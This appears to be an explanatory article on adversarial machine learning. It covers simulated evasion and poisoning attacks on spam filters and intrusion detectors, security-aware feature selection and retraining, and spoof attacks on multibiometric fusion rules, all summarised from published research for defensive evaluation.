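# Simulated attacks as a way to find classifier weaknesses and test defences before real attackers arrive

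## What a simulated attack is and why designers use one

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. A spam filter separates legitimate email from spam, an intrusion detector separates normal network traffic from suspicious traffic, and a fingerprint lock separates the owner from everybody else. For each of these programs, some people gain from its mistakes and will alter an email, a data packet or a fingertip to cause them. A simulated attack is an attack that a classifier's designer generates to test it, usually before anyone relies on it. The designer often changes only the numbers that the classifier would have received from a spam email or a fake finger, without making either.

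The research field around such tests is called adversarial machine learning. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) date its start to 2004, when researchers began to show that a few well-chosen wording changes could get spam past simple filters and leave the message readable.

### From an email to a score

A spam filter of this kind first converts each email into a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents it. In one common scheme, the list has an entry for each word in a fixed vocabulary, set to 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The classifier then computes a score from this list alone. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, has a weight for each word and adds the weights of the words present to a constant. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores separate the legitimate messages from the spam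 in a labelled collection as well as possible.

A toy spam filter might give "cheap" a weight of 2, "winner" 1.5 and "meeting" −1.5, and add a constant of −1. An email that contains "cheap" and "winner" but not "meeting" has the feature vector (1, 1, 0) and the score 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5. The filter classifies an email as spam if its score exceeds the decision threshold, so with a threshold of 0, this email counts as spam. Raising the threshold sends fewer legitimate emails to the spam folder but lets more spam reach the inbox. Similarly, a face recognition system scores the similarity between the submitted face and a stored template, and accepts the claimed identity if the score exceeds an acceptance threshold.

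Now suppose the spammer misspells "cheap" as "che4p", an example from *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013), and adds the word "meeting". The vector becomes (0, 1, 1) and the score is 1.5 − 1.5 − 1 = −1, so the email goes through, and its reader still understands the offer.

The designer can test for this in two ways. In an input-level attack, somebody changes the actual object, here by rewriting the email, and sends it through the whole filter. A feature-level attack leaves the email alone and changes its feature values directly from (1, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1). Both attacks produce the same score, but a short program can repeat the feature-level change on every stored spam email without anyone rewriting a message. Many papers use the terms "problem space" and "feature space" instead, including *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,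 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The shortcut can produce vectors that match no real object. If the toy filter also had an entry for the length of the message, a designer could write down a vector with "cheap" present and a length of zero words, but no email would produce it. An email could produce a vector with every selling word removed, but that email would no longer sell anything. A feature-level change is realisable if some working real object would produce it. Vassilev and colleagues cite two research groups working on network traffic, phishing and malicious web domains. Both found that attack methods from continuous domains such as images gave infeasible examples in their own areas.

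### Why ordinary testing misses an opponent

Designers commonly use cross-validation to estimate how well a classifier will perform. The designer splits a labelled collection into, say, ten parts, trains the classifier on nine, tests it on the tenth, repeats this until each part has been the test set once, and averages the results. This exposes a classifier that has only memorised its examples. The procedure assumes stationarity, meaning that the data the classifier receives in use follow the same distribution as the data in the collection.

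An opponent breaks that assumption on purpose. If no email in the collection contains "che4p", the toy filter can get a perfect result in all ten rounds even though two edited words defeat it. Collecting more email of the same sort only makes the irrelevant estimate more precise. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first published in a journal in 2014) distinguishes this problem from ordinary drift, where the data change over time without anyone steering them. Under drift, the designer wants to know how quickly a classifier recovers after a change, whereas with an opponent the designer wants to know, before deployment, which changes somebody could force.

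The opponent can interfere at two points. Evasion means altering a malicious item so that a trained classifier accepts it, as with the misspelt email. Poisoning means inserting items into the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong boundary between the categories. Poisoning matters most for systems that retrain on data from daily operation, because the opponent can supply some of that data. Older papers call evasion "exploratory" and poisoning "causative".

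The NIST taxonomy uses the newer terms slightly differently. Its glossary defines poisoning more broadly, to include tampering with the training process or the model itself as well as the data. The glossary has no entry for evasion, but the main text explains it through the adversarial example, a test item modified, often only minimally, to cause a misclassification. In security work the size of the change doesn't matter, and Biggio and Roli call the belief that adversarial examples must be minimally changed the main misconception about evasion. A spammer wants the email to get past the filter by as wide a margin as possible and will make any change that leaves the message useful.

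### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

Roli and colleagues describe security classifiers as usually developing in a reactive cycle. An attacker studies the system and devises an attack. The designer then analyses samples of the attack seen in service, and retrains the classifier or adds features that detect it. For example, once "che4p" has appeared in enough spam, retraining gives it a spam weight, and the attacker switches to another spelling.

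Image spam went through several rounds of this. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside pictures, where text filters could not read it. After very large volumes of image spam in 2006 and 2007, companies and researchers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that reads text in pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which defeated both defences. Biggio and Roli remark that this noise looked much like the noise websites use in CAPTCHAs to keep spam bots out. Researchers responded with classifiers trained on the visual features of the images. Image spam has since declined, though Roli and colleagues leave open whether the defences caused the decline or whether pictures took too much of spammers' time and bandwidth.

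In the proactive cycle, the designer also plays the attacker before deployment. The designer models the attacker, simulates the attack, measures its effect, and repairs the classifier if the effect is serious. The designer then repeats these steps on the repaired classifier before putting it into service.

Roli and colleagues present this as a complement to the reactive cycle, since designers will still have to respond to attacks that nobody foresaw. They claim that it delays attackers. When known attacks no longer work, an attacker needs more time, skill and money to find a new one, so the classifier should stay useful for longer with less supervision. This argument is reasonable, but neither their paper nor the longer one on the framework measures the delay in a deployed system.

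### Modelling the attacker

A designer has to choose which attack to simulate. According to Biggio and colleagues, most researchers before 2014 chose case by case, using techniques that suited one application and one classifier. In their framework, the designer starts with an adversary model, a set of stated assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and derives the attack from it.

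An attacker's goal combines the kind of harm with its breadth. The attacker may want to get a malicious item accepted (an integrity violation), make the system useless to its legitimate users (an availability violation), or extract confidential information from it (a privacy violation). The attack may target one particular item or person, or any item at all. The designer then writes the goal as a quantity to maximise, such as the fraction of all spam that the filter accepts.

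For knowledge, the framework lists five things that an attacker may or may not have:

- the training data
- the set of features
- the learning algorithm and the type of decision rule it produces
- the trained parameters, such as the word weights
- feedback from the classifier on items the attacker submits

Designers can test the worst case by assuming that the attacker knows everything about the system. This follows the principle of security by design, that a system should stay secure even if its details leak. They can also assume an attacker with limited knowledge, who can collect similar data, train a substitute classifier, and prepare the attack on that. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker knows nothing at all. Somebody attacking a malware detector has to find out at least whether it examines a program's code or its behaviour, because adding code that never runs will not affect a detector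 that watches behaviour.

Capability covers what the attacker can change: training data or test data, the proportion of malicious items, how many items in each class, which features, and by how much. The framework includes the requirement that changes be realisable as constraints on capability. Features that depend on one another must change together, and a malicious item must still serve its purpose.

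The attack strategy is then the one that best achieves the attacker's goal within those limits. Biggio and colleagues assume a rational attacker, but real ones are often cruder. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. An optimal simulated attack is therefore better for estimating how much damage an attacker with given means could do than for predicting what the next attacker will try.

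### Building the attacked test set

The framework next turns these assumptions into data. Three variables describe each item. Y is its true class, legitimate (L) or malicious (M). X is its feature vector. A marks manipulation, and is true if the attacker has altered the item and false otherwise. Their joint distribution factors into three parts:

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A)

The first factor gives the proportion of each class, the second gives the share of each class that the attacker manipulates, and the third gives the distribution of feature vectors in each class, separately for manipulated and unmanipulated samples. Ordinary evaluation is the case where A is always false.

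Biggio and colleagues assume that items the attacker has not touched keep the distribution they had in the original collection, so the designer only has to model the manipulated ones. There is seldom a formula for the manipulated items, but the designer can instead use a set of example attack vectors, generated with any simulation technique that suits the application. The older, application-specific methods fit into the general scheme as ways to generate these examples.

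A resampling algorithm then builds a test set of any desired size by repeating three draws:

1. Draw a class y from p(Y).
2. Draw a value a, manipulated or not, from p(A|Y = y).
3. Draw a feature vector from the pool for that combination of y and a, putting it back afterwards, or from the formula if there is one.

Suppose that 40% of email is spam and that the attacker manipulates half of the spam and no legitimate mail (the numbers are again invented). A test set of 1,000 emails will then contain about 600 legitimate emails, 200 ordinary spam emails and 200 manipulated ones. The designer can try a different scenario by changing a probability or replacing one of the pools. To simulate a poisoning attack, the designer uses the same procedure to build the training set and leaves the test set unchanged. Cross-validation still supplies the original pairs of training and test sets, and the designer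 averages the results over the pairs as usual.

If the designer makes attack vectors by altering each stored spam email in one fixed way, there can be no more distinct attacks than stored spam emails, however large the test set grows. In some poisoning attacks, each inserted item depends on the training data as it stands after the previous insertion, so the algorithm has to generate those items last, one at a time. Attacks on several components at once, such as the face and fingerprint checks in a single system, need several markers in place of the single A. Biggio and colleagues tested a system of this kind by substituting stored match scores, without making a fake face or fingerprint.

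### The security curve

Designers do not know how strong real attacks will be, so a test at a single attack strength is of limited use. The framework repeats the evaluation at increasing strengths and plots the classifier's performance against attack strength to produce a security curve. In the framework's spam experiment, strength is the number of words changed per email, and in its intrusion experiment, it is the share of poisoned items in the training data. The point at strength zero is the ordinary test result.

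Biggio and Roli illustrate how to use the curve with two hypothetical classifiers. One is more accurate when nobody attacks, but its performance drops faster as the attack gets stronger, and the two curves cross. A designer with only the cross-validation result would pick the more accurate classifier, but may well pick the other after seeing the curves, depending on how strong an attack seems likely.

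They also report real curves from their own work on the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot. The system sorted images into 28 kinds of object, such as cups and detergents. One version had a defence that rejected any image whose internal representation in the network lay too far from those of the known training examples. The defence worked against small changes to the image, though it caused some extra errors on unaltered images. It failed when the changes were larger, because the network's internal features for the altered images became indistinguishable from those of the wrong class, even though a person would not have mistaken the picture for a different object. A designer who tested only small changes would have missed this failure and approved the defence.

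### Testing a repair

Designers can also use simulated attacks to strengthen a classifier, by training it on them as well as on ordinary data. This is called adversarial training. Biggio and colleagues proposed adding simulated attack samples to the training set and mentioned encouraging preliminary results. In the NIST taxonomy, the term refers to a more demanding procedure, in which designers repeatedly generate new adversarial examples during training and add them with their correct labels. Vassilev and colleagues count this among the few defences against evasion that have proven resilient. They note that it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary data and requires a lot of computation.

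A repaired classifier will often withstand the attack that prompted the repair, but this is weak evidence that it is secure. A stronger test is an adaptive attack, which the tester optimises afresh against the defence, using knowledge of how the defence works. In NIST's report, Vassilev and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as part of testing with full knowledge of the system, and hold that new defences need to face strong ones. They cite work in which Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get around 13 existing defences, and other work in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples.

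In 2013, as Biggio and Roli recount, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack succeeded for 0.025% of the malicious files, and they attributed this robustness to the classifier's nonlinear form. But the attack was of a type suited to linear classifiers. Other researchers then built an attack that used the nonlinear classifier's gradient, the direction in which its score changes fastest, and Šrndić and Laskov later used that attack to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

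### Three meanings of "unseen"

Designers often say that a defence holds against unseen attacks, but "unseen" can mean very different things. For example, a designer might have tested a spam filter against every possible change of up to ten words per email.

A future spam message may contain "che4p" when the training data already includes many other messages with that spelling. The message is a new sample of a known kind, so cross-validation deals with it adequately and no simulation is needed.

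A spammer may also invent a spelling of "cheap" that no one has used before. The simulated family of attacks already includes it, because every misspelling of "cheap" changes the toy filter's vector in the same way, turning the entry for "cheap" from 1 to 0. Feature-level simulation therefore lets the designer cover new spellings without having to think of them.

A spammer may also leave the words alone and poison the data on which the filter retrains. That attack is outside the ten-word family, so a simulation of changed words, however thorough, provides no evidence about it. The family includes only some image spam. Moving the text into a picture removes the spam words from the vector, and each removed word counts as a change. A message with six spam words is therefore within the ten-word limit, but one with forty is not.

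An unseen attack is most usefully defined as an attack of a kind absent from the data used to build or tune the classifier. A fresh email containing the familiar "che4p" does not qualify. NIST's glossary has no term for these distinctions. Its nearest term, "out-of-distribution", refers to data collected at a different time and possibly under different conditions, but does not specify whether anyone caused the difference on purpose. Roli and colleagues concede that the proactive approach does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the adversary. When a designer reports success against unseen attacks, the meaning of that result therefore depends largely on how the designer defined the family of simulated attacks and whether the unseen attacks belonged to it.

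### Limits of the framework

Biggio and colleagues admit two limits that they regard as intrinsic. The evaluation is empirical, so its results depend on the data. A security curve computed from one collection of email might rank classifiers differently from a curve computed from another. Designers could instead derive the effect of an attack mathematically, but they would need a full analytical model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which may be very difficult to develop for a real application.

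The other limit is that the framework, because it applies to any classifier, offers only high-level guidance on how to simulate an attack. The designer must state which features an attacker can change and how far. For malware, this requires knowing how much an author can change a program before it stops working, which the framework does not supply. If the designer gets this wrong, the procedure will not reveal the error, because a curve computed from changes that no working program could contain looks as orderly as any other.

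## Choosing a spam filter and an intrusion detector by simulated attack

The designer of a filter that looks only at words can state fairly well what an attacker can change. Spammers can add any word to a message and misspell most words and still be understood, so nearly every change to the feature vector corresponds to a message they could send. This makes spam filters convenient for simulating feature-level attacks, and several early studies used them.

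### Early simulations of added words

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who loses points for every change to a message. Their filter used naive Bayes, which weights each word by how often it occurs in spam relative to legitimate mail. In the simplest scenario, the simulated spammer could only add words. The spammer lost 1 point for each added word and gained 20 for a spam email that got through, so it would add up to 20 words.

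The test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails the list had received. The filter missed 94 spam emails before the attack and all 481 after it. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the attack. For each incoming message, it works out which spam emails the spammer would have turned into that message, and counts their probability as evidence of spam. This filter missed 93 emails when the spammer added words and 164 when the spammer used synonyms. However, the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and method, and the spammer kept attacking the old filter. An attack adapted to the new filter would have been a harder test of its apparently complete recovery against added words.

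They took a step in that direction by letting the two sides respond to each other over many rounds, with the spammer attacking a naive Bayes copy of the latest filter. In the word-adding scenario, the contest never settled. Once the spammer adds a "good" word to many spam messages, the next filter counts that word as a sign of spam. The spammer then drops the word, and a later filter treats it as good again.

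The simulated spammer so far had perfect knowledge of the filter, an assumption that Lowd and Meek called unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they examined two filters to estimate what a less informed spammer could do. Both filters were built from 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, another name for logistic regression, which sets its weights to separate the two classes directly. When both filters were set to reject 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam emails.

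The maximum entropy filter also had more extreme weights. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights of both filters so that adding words with a total weight of −1 would get half of the blocked spam through. On that scale, the most negative weight was −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter. A spammer who knew the weights would therefore probably need fewer words to get past the maximum entropy filter, even though it was more accurate.

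To simulate a spammer who has to guess which words to add, Lowd and Meek chose words that are common in public texts, such as news articles, but rare in spam. They then calculated from the filters' weights how many of these words it would take to get half of the blocked spam through. With the most suitable texts, it took 112 words for naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. Three of the four text sources worked better against naive Bayes, so the ranking of the two filters can depend on what the attacker knows. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers were already adding them. A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed only about 30 words against either one. Based on preliminary results, Lowd and Meek suggested retraining the filters frequently with extra copies of the most recent messages.

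### The best attack on a linear filter

If a filter is linear, a designer can calculate the worst case exactly. In symbols, the score is

g(x) = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where the x's are the entries of the feature vector, the w's are the word weights, and w₀ is the constant, called the bias. The filter flags a message as spam if the score is 0 or more. Suppose the attacker knows all the weights and may change at most n words.

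The attacker can lower the score only by misspelling a word with a positive weight or inserting a word with a negative weight. Either change lowers the score by the absolute value of the word's weight. Each change uses one unit of the budget, and the reductions add up, so the attacker should make the largest ones first. Replacing a smaller reduction with a larger one that was left out would lower the score further with the same number of changes.

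The attack program goes through the words in order of decreasing absolute weight, changes each word where doing so lowers the score, and stops when it reaches the limit on changes. It needs no search or trial and error. If the filter is linear and any word can be changed, no other attack with the same number of changes can lower the score further.

Two invented filters, A and B, both have a bias of −1. Filter A gives three spam words the weights 4, 1 and 1, and two good words the weights −3 and −0.5. Filter B gives the spam words 2, 2 and 2, and the good words −1 and −1. A message with all three spam words and neither good word scores 5 on both filters. The best attack on A misspells the word with weight 4 and then inserts the word with weight −3. The best attack on B misspells the three spam words one after another.

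| Words changed | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 |

The message gets past A after two changes and past B after three. Both filters flag the original message with the same score, so an ordinary test on it would show no difference between them. A depends heavily on two words, whereas B spreads its weight more evenly. Researchers later tried to build this more even weighting into Android malware detectors.

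### Choosing among eight spam filters

Biggio and colleagues applied this attack to a realistic design decision in 2014. They took the first 20,000 emails, in chronological order, from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 75,000 real messages. They trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the rest. The designer in their example has to choose between two learning algorithms, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary to leave a wide margin between the classes. The designer also has to choose a vocabulary of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words, making eight possible filters.

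The simulated spammer knew each filter's weights and altered every spam email in the test set, but no legitimate ones. The researchers plotted the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail wrongly rejected, over all decision thresholds, and took the area under the curve up to the point where 10% of legitimate mail was rejected. They stopped at 10% because losing a legitimate email does much more harm than letting a spam email through. A perfect filter scores 0.1.

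The eight filters performed very similarly without an attack, so ordinary testing gave the designer no reason to prefer one. Under attack, their scores fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly outperformed the other seven at every attack strength, and the designer could choose it without giving up any accuracy on ordinary mail.

Even the best of the eight filters failed. Every filter's score reached zero after 30 to 50 word changes per email. At zero, a filter would catch none of the altered spam, even if its designer accepted losing one legitimate email in ten. A long message can easily absorb 50 changes, so the result is also a reason not to rely on words alone.

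The figure of 30 to 50 words applies to a spammer who can read the filter's weights. A spammer who had to guess would probably need many more, since guessed lists of over 100 words got only half of the blocked spam past the Hotmail filters. Biggio and colleagues did not compare their simulation with real spammers' results against the same filters, so their experiment is better evidence about which filter to choose than about how long any of them would stay effective.

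With the simulation, this comparison took little work. The words most useful to an attacker differ from filter to filter, so testing with real emails would have meant rewriting all the spam in the test set for each of the eight filters and again for each number of changes.

### Poisoning an intrusion detector

In the same paper, Biggio and colleagues simulated a poisoning attack on an intrusion detector. Some detectors compare network traffic with signatures of known intrusions, so they miss new ones. An anomaly detector instead learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything different. Because normal traffic changes, the operator periodically retrains the detector on recent, unlabelled traffic, and an attacker can use this retraining to make a planned intrusion look normal.

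The detector in the experiment represented each network packet by 256 numbers, which recorded how often each possible byte value occurred in its content. It used a one-class SVM, which trains on a single class, here normal traffic, and gives high scores to packets that resemble it. The designer had to choose a setting called γ (gamma), which controls how far the influence of each training packet extends. With a large γ, a training packet raises the scores only of packets very similar to it, while a smaller γ extends its influence to less similar packets and makes the scores vary more smoothly. Biggio and colleagues compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 0.01.

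They trained the detector on 20,000 normal packets that a web server received on one day. The test set contained 20,000 normal packets from the next day and 205 packets from real intrusions. To simulate the poisoning, they copied the feature vectors of those 205 intrusion packets into the training set, in increasing numbers, until the copies made up half of it. They stopped there because they considered it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the training data.

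They built no packets to match the poisoned feature vectors, but they gave a reason to think such packets could exist, at least as far as the byte counts go. The features count bytes and ignore their order, so shuffling the content of an intrusive packet makes it harmless without changing its feature vector. An operator may screen the training traffic for known intrusions, but a harmless packet would pass the screening.

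On clean data, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01, so a designer who relied on ordinary testing would have chosen it. But it already performed worse when about 1% of the training data was poisoned. With γ = 0.01, performance stayed almost as high as on clean data until more than 30% of the training data was poisoned, and then declined only slightly.

Biggio and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the scores. With γ = 0.5, the detector forms a narrow peak around each training packet, including the poisoned ones, and the later intrusions fall on those peaks. With γ = 0.01, the far more numerous normal packets determine the scores, so those around the intrusions stay low. Poisoning 1% of this training set takes about 200 vectors, roughly one for each of the 205 intrusions in the test.

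The simulated attack copies test items into the training data, which would invalidate most machine learning experiments. The copying is partly realistic here, because attackers know which intrusion they are planning and can prepare for it. In the simulation, though, one attacker prepares for all 205 intrusions at once, every poisoned packet ends up in the training data, and the byte counts of the later intrusions exactly match the prepared ones. A real attacker would probably not achieve all three.

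For that reason the percentages should be read as a worst case for this kind of poisoning, not as a forecast of how much poisoned traffic a real attacker would need. The good result for γ = 0.01 is more useful, because a setting that withstands exact copies should also withstand less exact ones. The bad result for γ = 0.5 is harder to interpret, since a realistic attack might need far more than 1% to do the same damage. Even so, the results fairly clearly favour γ = 0.01. It is slightly less accurate on clean data, but the designer should accept that unless confident that nobody can supply even 1% of the training traffic. The argument that copying is the attacker's best strategy is intuitive, but Biggio and colleagues do not prove it.

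### Selecting words with the attacker in mind

Both experiments used simulated attacks to choose among finished classifiers. A designer can also run the simulation while building one. Designers often save computing time by keeping only the features that contribute most to accuracy. This can make a classifier easier to evade, because an attacker may need fewer changes when the decision depends on fewer words.

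Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, proposed selecting features for accuracy and security together. Their method looks for the set of features that maximises

G + λS

where G is the classifier's accuracy on ordinary data, S is the average smallest number of changes that gets a malicious item past it, and λ (lambda) sets how much security counts relative to accuracy. For the invented message above, the smallest number of changes was 2 for filter A and 3 for filter B. S is the average of this number over all the malicious items.

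The forward version of the method starts with no features. It tries adding each available feature in turn, trains a classifier with it, simulates the best attack on that classifier, and keeps the feature that gives the highest total. It repeats this until it has as many features as the designer wants. A backward version starts with all the features and removes them one at a time.

Zhang and colleagues tested the forward version on TREC 2007 emails with a vocabulary of 500 words and a linear SVM. They chose λ so that added security would lower the share of spam caught without an attack by at most one percentage point. They then compared these security-aware filters with ones built by ordinary selection, at a threshold that rejected 1% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, the difference was not statistically significant. With up to 20 changed words per email, the security-aware filters always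 caught significantly more spam.

This also held when the simulated spammer did not know the filter's weights and prepared the attack on a substitute filter trained on 500 other emails. But the gain only delayed evasion. A spammer who had just the substitute but knew the selected words could get past the real filter almost every time by changing 20 of them.

The results were less consistent for a detector of malicious PDF files. Its features counted keywords in the file's structure, and the simulated attacker could only add keywords, because removing one may corrupt the file. The security-aware detector usually did better, but when the attacker knew the detector fully, few of the differences were statistically significant. The features it selected tended to have higher values in malicious files than in legitimate ones, and an attacker who can only add keywords cannot lower those values. This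 suggests a simpler defence, since a designer could prefer such features without simulating any attack.

Such a shortcut would be useful because the full method takes a lot of computation. Selecting 100 words out of 500 means considering about 45,000 candidate sets. Zhang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which raises the number of filters to train and attack to about 225,000. They point out that designers usually select features before deployment, when speed matters less. The method would not be feasible if the simulated attacks had to rewrite emails instead of changing feature vectors.

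Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the simulated attack with a quick measure of how evenly a linear filter spreads its weights, since earlier work had suggested that even weights make evasion harder. Across 200 trained filters, the correlation between this measure and the number of changes an attacker needed was almost zero. They suggest the measure fails because it ignores the data. A filter can have perfectly even weights and still be easy to evade if most spam scores barely above the threshold.

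### Retraining on simulated evasions

A designer can also keep all the features and use adversarial training, which Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned into a procedure that works with any learning algorithm:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious item in that data, compute the attacker's best evasion of the current classifier.
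3. Add every new evasion to the training data, labelled as malicious, and train again.
4. Repeat until no new evasions appear.

In their experiments this took between 5 and 20 rounds. The procedure keeps the evasions from all earlier rounds, which prevents the endless cycle that Dalvi and colleagues observed. In their repeated game, each new naive Bayes model learned only from the latest round of attacks, so a word that the spammer had stopped using could become a good word again. If the number of possible evasions is finite, the retraining procedure must eventually stop.

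Li and colleagues also proved what the final classifier achieves. A learning algorithm minimises a loss, which is a total penalty for errors on the training data. When the procedure stops, the training data contain the best evasion of the final classifier for every malicious item. The loss therefore counts all of those evasions, and also the original malicious items and the evasions from earlier rounds. Since no penalty is negative, this total is at least as large as the loss on legitimate items and final evasions alone. That loss, in turn, is at least as large as the lowest loss under attack that any classifier of the same type could reach:

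lowest possible loss under attack ≤ final classifier's loss under attack ≤ final training loss

So a low training loss at the end guarantees a low loss under attack, but only on the training data and for the type of attack in step 2. The guarantee also requires the program to find the attacker's best evasion each time, which is too hard to compute for many classifiers. Li and colleagues instead use an approximate search that picks a feature at random, changes it to the value that helps the attacker most, and repeats this until further changes help little. This search can miss the best evasion, so they run it from several random starting points and add an error term to the guarantee for the cases it still misses.

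They tested the procedure on emails from the Enron collection and on images of handwritten digits, with logistic regression, a linear SVM and a neural network. On a version of the email task with 30 word features, it did nearly as well as an older method that directly minimises the loss under attack but becomes too slow beyond about 30 features. With 2,000 word features, the ordinary linear classifiers became much less accurate when the attacker could make large changes with little penalty, whereas the accuracy of the retrained ones hardly depended on the strength of the attack. Retraining never significantly worsened performance on unaltered digit images, and sometimes improved it.

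Some of the simulated emails in the main experiment may be impossible to write. The features were relative word frequencies, and the attack could adjust each one separately, but in a real email, raising one word's share of the text lowers the share of the others. Li and colleagues report similar results for features that only record whether a word is present, which avoid this problem.

The retrained classifier also performed well in one test where the designer had wrongly assumed how the attacker's costs behave. The designer assumed that the cost of changing an email rises exponentially with the size of the change, but the attacker's cost rose quadratically. The attacker in this test still only changed words.

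Li and colleagues also compared their simulation with people. In an earlier experiment by Ke, Li and Vorobeychik, participants edited 10 spam and phishing emails to try to get them past an SVM filter, and the researchers built a statistical model of how people make such edits. Li and colleagues used this model to generate the evasions in step 2, then tested the retrained filter on the emails the participants had edited. The retrained filter caught clearly more of them than the ordinary filter did.

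The participants were much less successful at evading the filter than the optimised attacks. Li and colleagues conclude that automated attacks probably overestimate the risk considerably in many settings. That conclusion rests on only ten emails, and people who make a living from spam may be more skilled and persistent than participants in an experiment.

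## Fake fingerprints and faces: simulating match scores instead of making fakes

A designer can check a simulated attack on a spam filter by rewriting a few emails and running them through the filter, but the same check on a fingerprint lock requires fake fingers. One way to make one is to press a real finger into a plasticine-like material, then drip gelatin over the mould to form a cast. The designer needs casts for every person in the test, in every material an attacker might use, and has to try them on every sensor under consideration.

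A presentation attack, or spoofing, is the use of a fake fingerprint or face to fool a biometric system. It needs no advanced technical skill, so many people could attempt it. *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, by Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, cites an experiment in which a fingerprint system accepted 60% of attempts with fingers made of gum and gelatine.

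The designer can avoid making fakes because the system's decision depends only on match scores. Replacing an impostor's score with the score a fake would have received is a feature-level attack, and it takes a few lines of code. But the designer has to know what that score would be, and nobody can calculate in advance how well a latex finger will match a real one. Spam filtering is different because misspelling a word has an obvious effect on the filter's feature vector.

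### Match scores, errors and fusion

A program called a matcher scores how closely the finger or face matches the claimed user's stored template, and the system accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold.

A biometric system can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of impostors' attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine users' attempts that it rejects. A higher threshold lowers the first and raises the second. In ordinary tests, the impostors are people who present their own finger under another person's name, which researchers call a zero-effort attack. Fakes raise the false acceptance rate but don't affect the false rejection rate, because genuine users have no reason to use them.

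A multibiometric system checks several traits, such as a fingerprint and a face, and combines the match scores with a fusion rule. The rule might add or multiply the scores. A more elaborate rule, the likelihood ratio, divides each score's frequency among genuine users by its frequency among impostors and multiplies the results. If the designer knows both score distributions exactly, no other rule gives a lower false acceptance rate at the same false rejection rate.

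Faking one trait may be enough to fool such systems, although many researchers believed they were inherently harder to fool because an attacker would have to fake every trait. Suppose the likelihood ratio must reach 100 for acceptance. An ordinary impostor has a ratio of 1/200 for the fingerprint and 1/10 for the face, which multiply to 1/2,000, so the system rejects the claim. An excellent fake finger might raise the fingerprint ratio to 5,000. The product is then 500, and the system accepts the claim even though the face is wrong.

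A genuine user in bad light may have the same ratios as the attacker with the fake finger, 5,000 and 1/10. Any rule that rejects the attacker will then reject this user too, so the designer can't just require a good score from both matchers.

### Assuming perfect fakes

In *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (2009), Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju examined systems in which an attacker had successfully faked one trait. They made no fakes. According to Akhtar and colleagues, they assumed that the attacker could copy the target's fingerprint exactly, so that fake fingerprints would have the same score distribution as genuine ones. They could therefore give impostors the fingerprint scores of genuine users and leave the impostors' face scores unchanged. The false acceptance rate rose dramatically, whether the system combined the scores by weighted sum or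 by likelihood ratio. In a follow-up, *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju found that the rate rose dramatically whichever of the two traits the attacker faked.

Biggio and colleagues made the same assumption in the biometric experiment of their 2014 paper on the general framework. They took real match scores for 517 people from a collection published by NIST. For each matcher, every person had one genuine score and 516 impostor scores from comparisons with everyone else. The researchers fitted a likelihood ratio rule to 80% of the data. In the remaining 20%, they replaced either the face score or the fingerprint score of every impostor with that of a randomly chosen genuine user.

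At a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users, the system falsely accepted 0.1% of impostors in ordinary testing, 10% with perfect fake faces, and about 70% with perfect fake fingerprints. An attacker who copied one fingerprint perfectly would therefore usually get in without trying to fake the face.

*Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) reported a less bleak result. It modelled scores ranging from ordinary to completely spoofed, and found that combined systems were generally, though not always, more robust than single matchers. Whether a second trait helps seems to depend on the fusion rule and the quality of the fake.

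Rodrigues and colleagues also proposed two fusion rules meant to withstand fakes, one based on fuzzy logic and the other an extension of the likelihood ratio. The extended rule counts simulated fake scores among those an impostor might have. Its designer states the probability r that an impostor attempts a fake at all, and the probability c that a fake of a given trait fails. With two traits, there are three possible attacks (finger, face or both), each with probability r/3. The probability that a fake finger succeeds and no fake face does is then

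(r/3)(1 − c₁) + (r/3)(1 − c₁)c₂ = (r/3)(1 − c₁)(1 + c₂)

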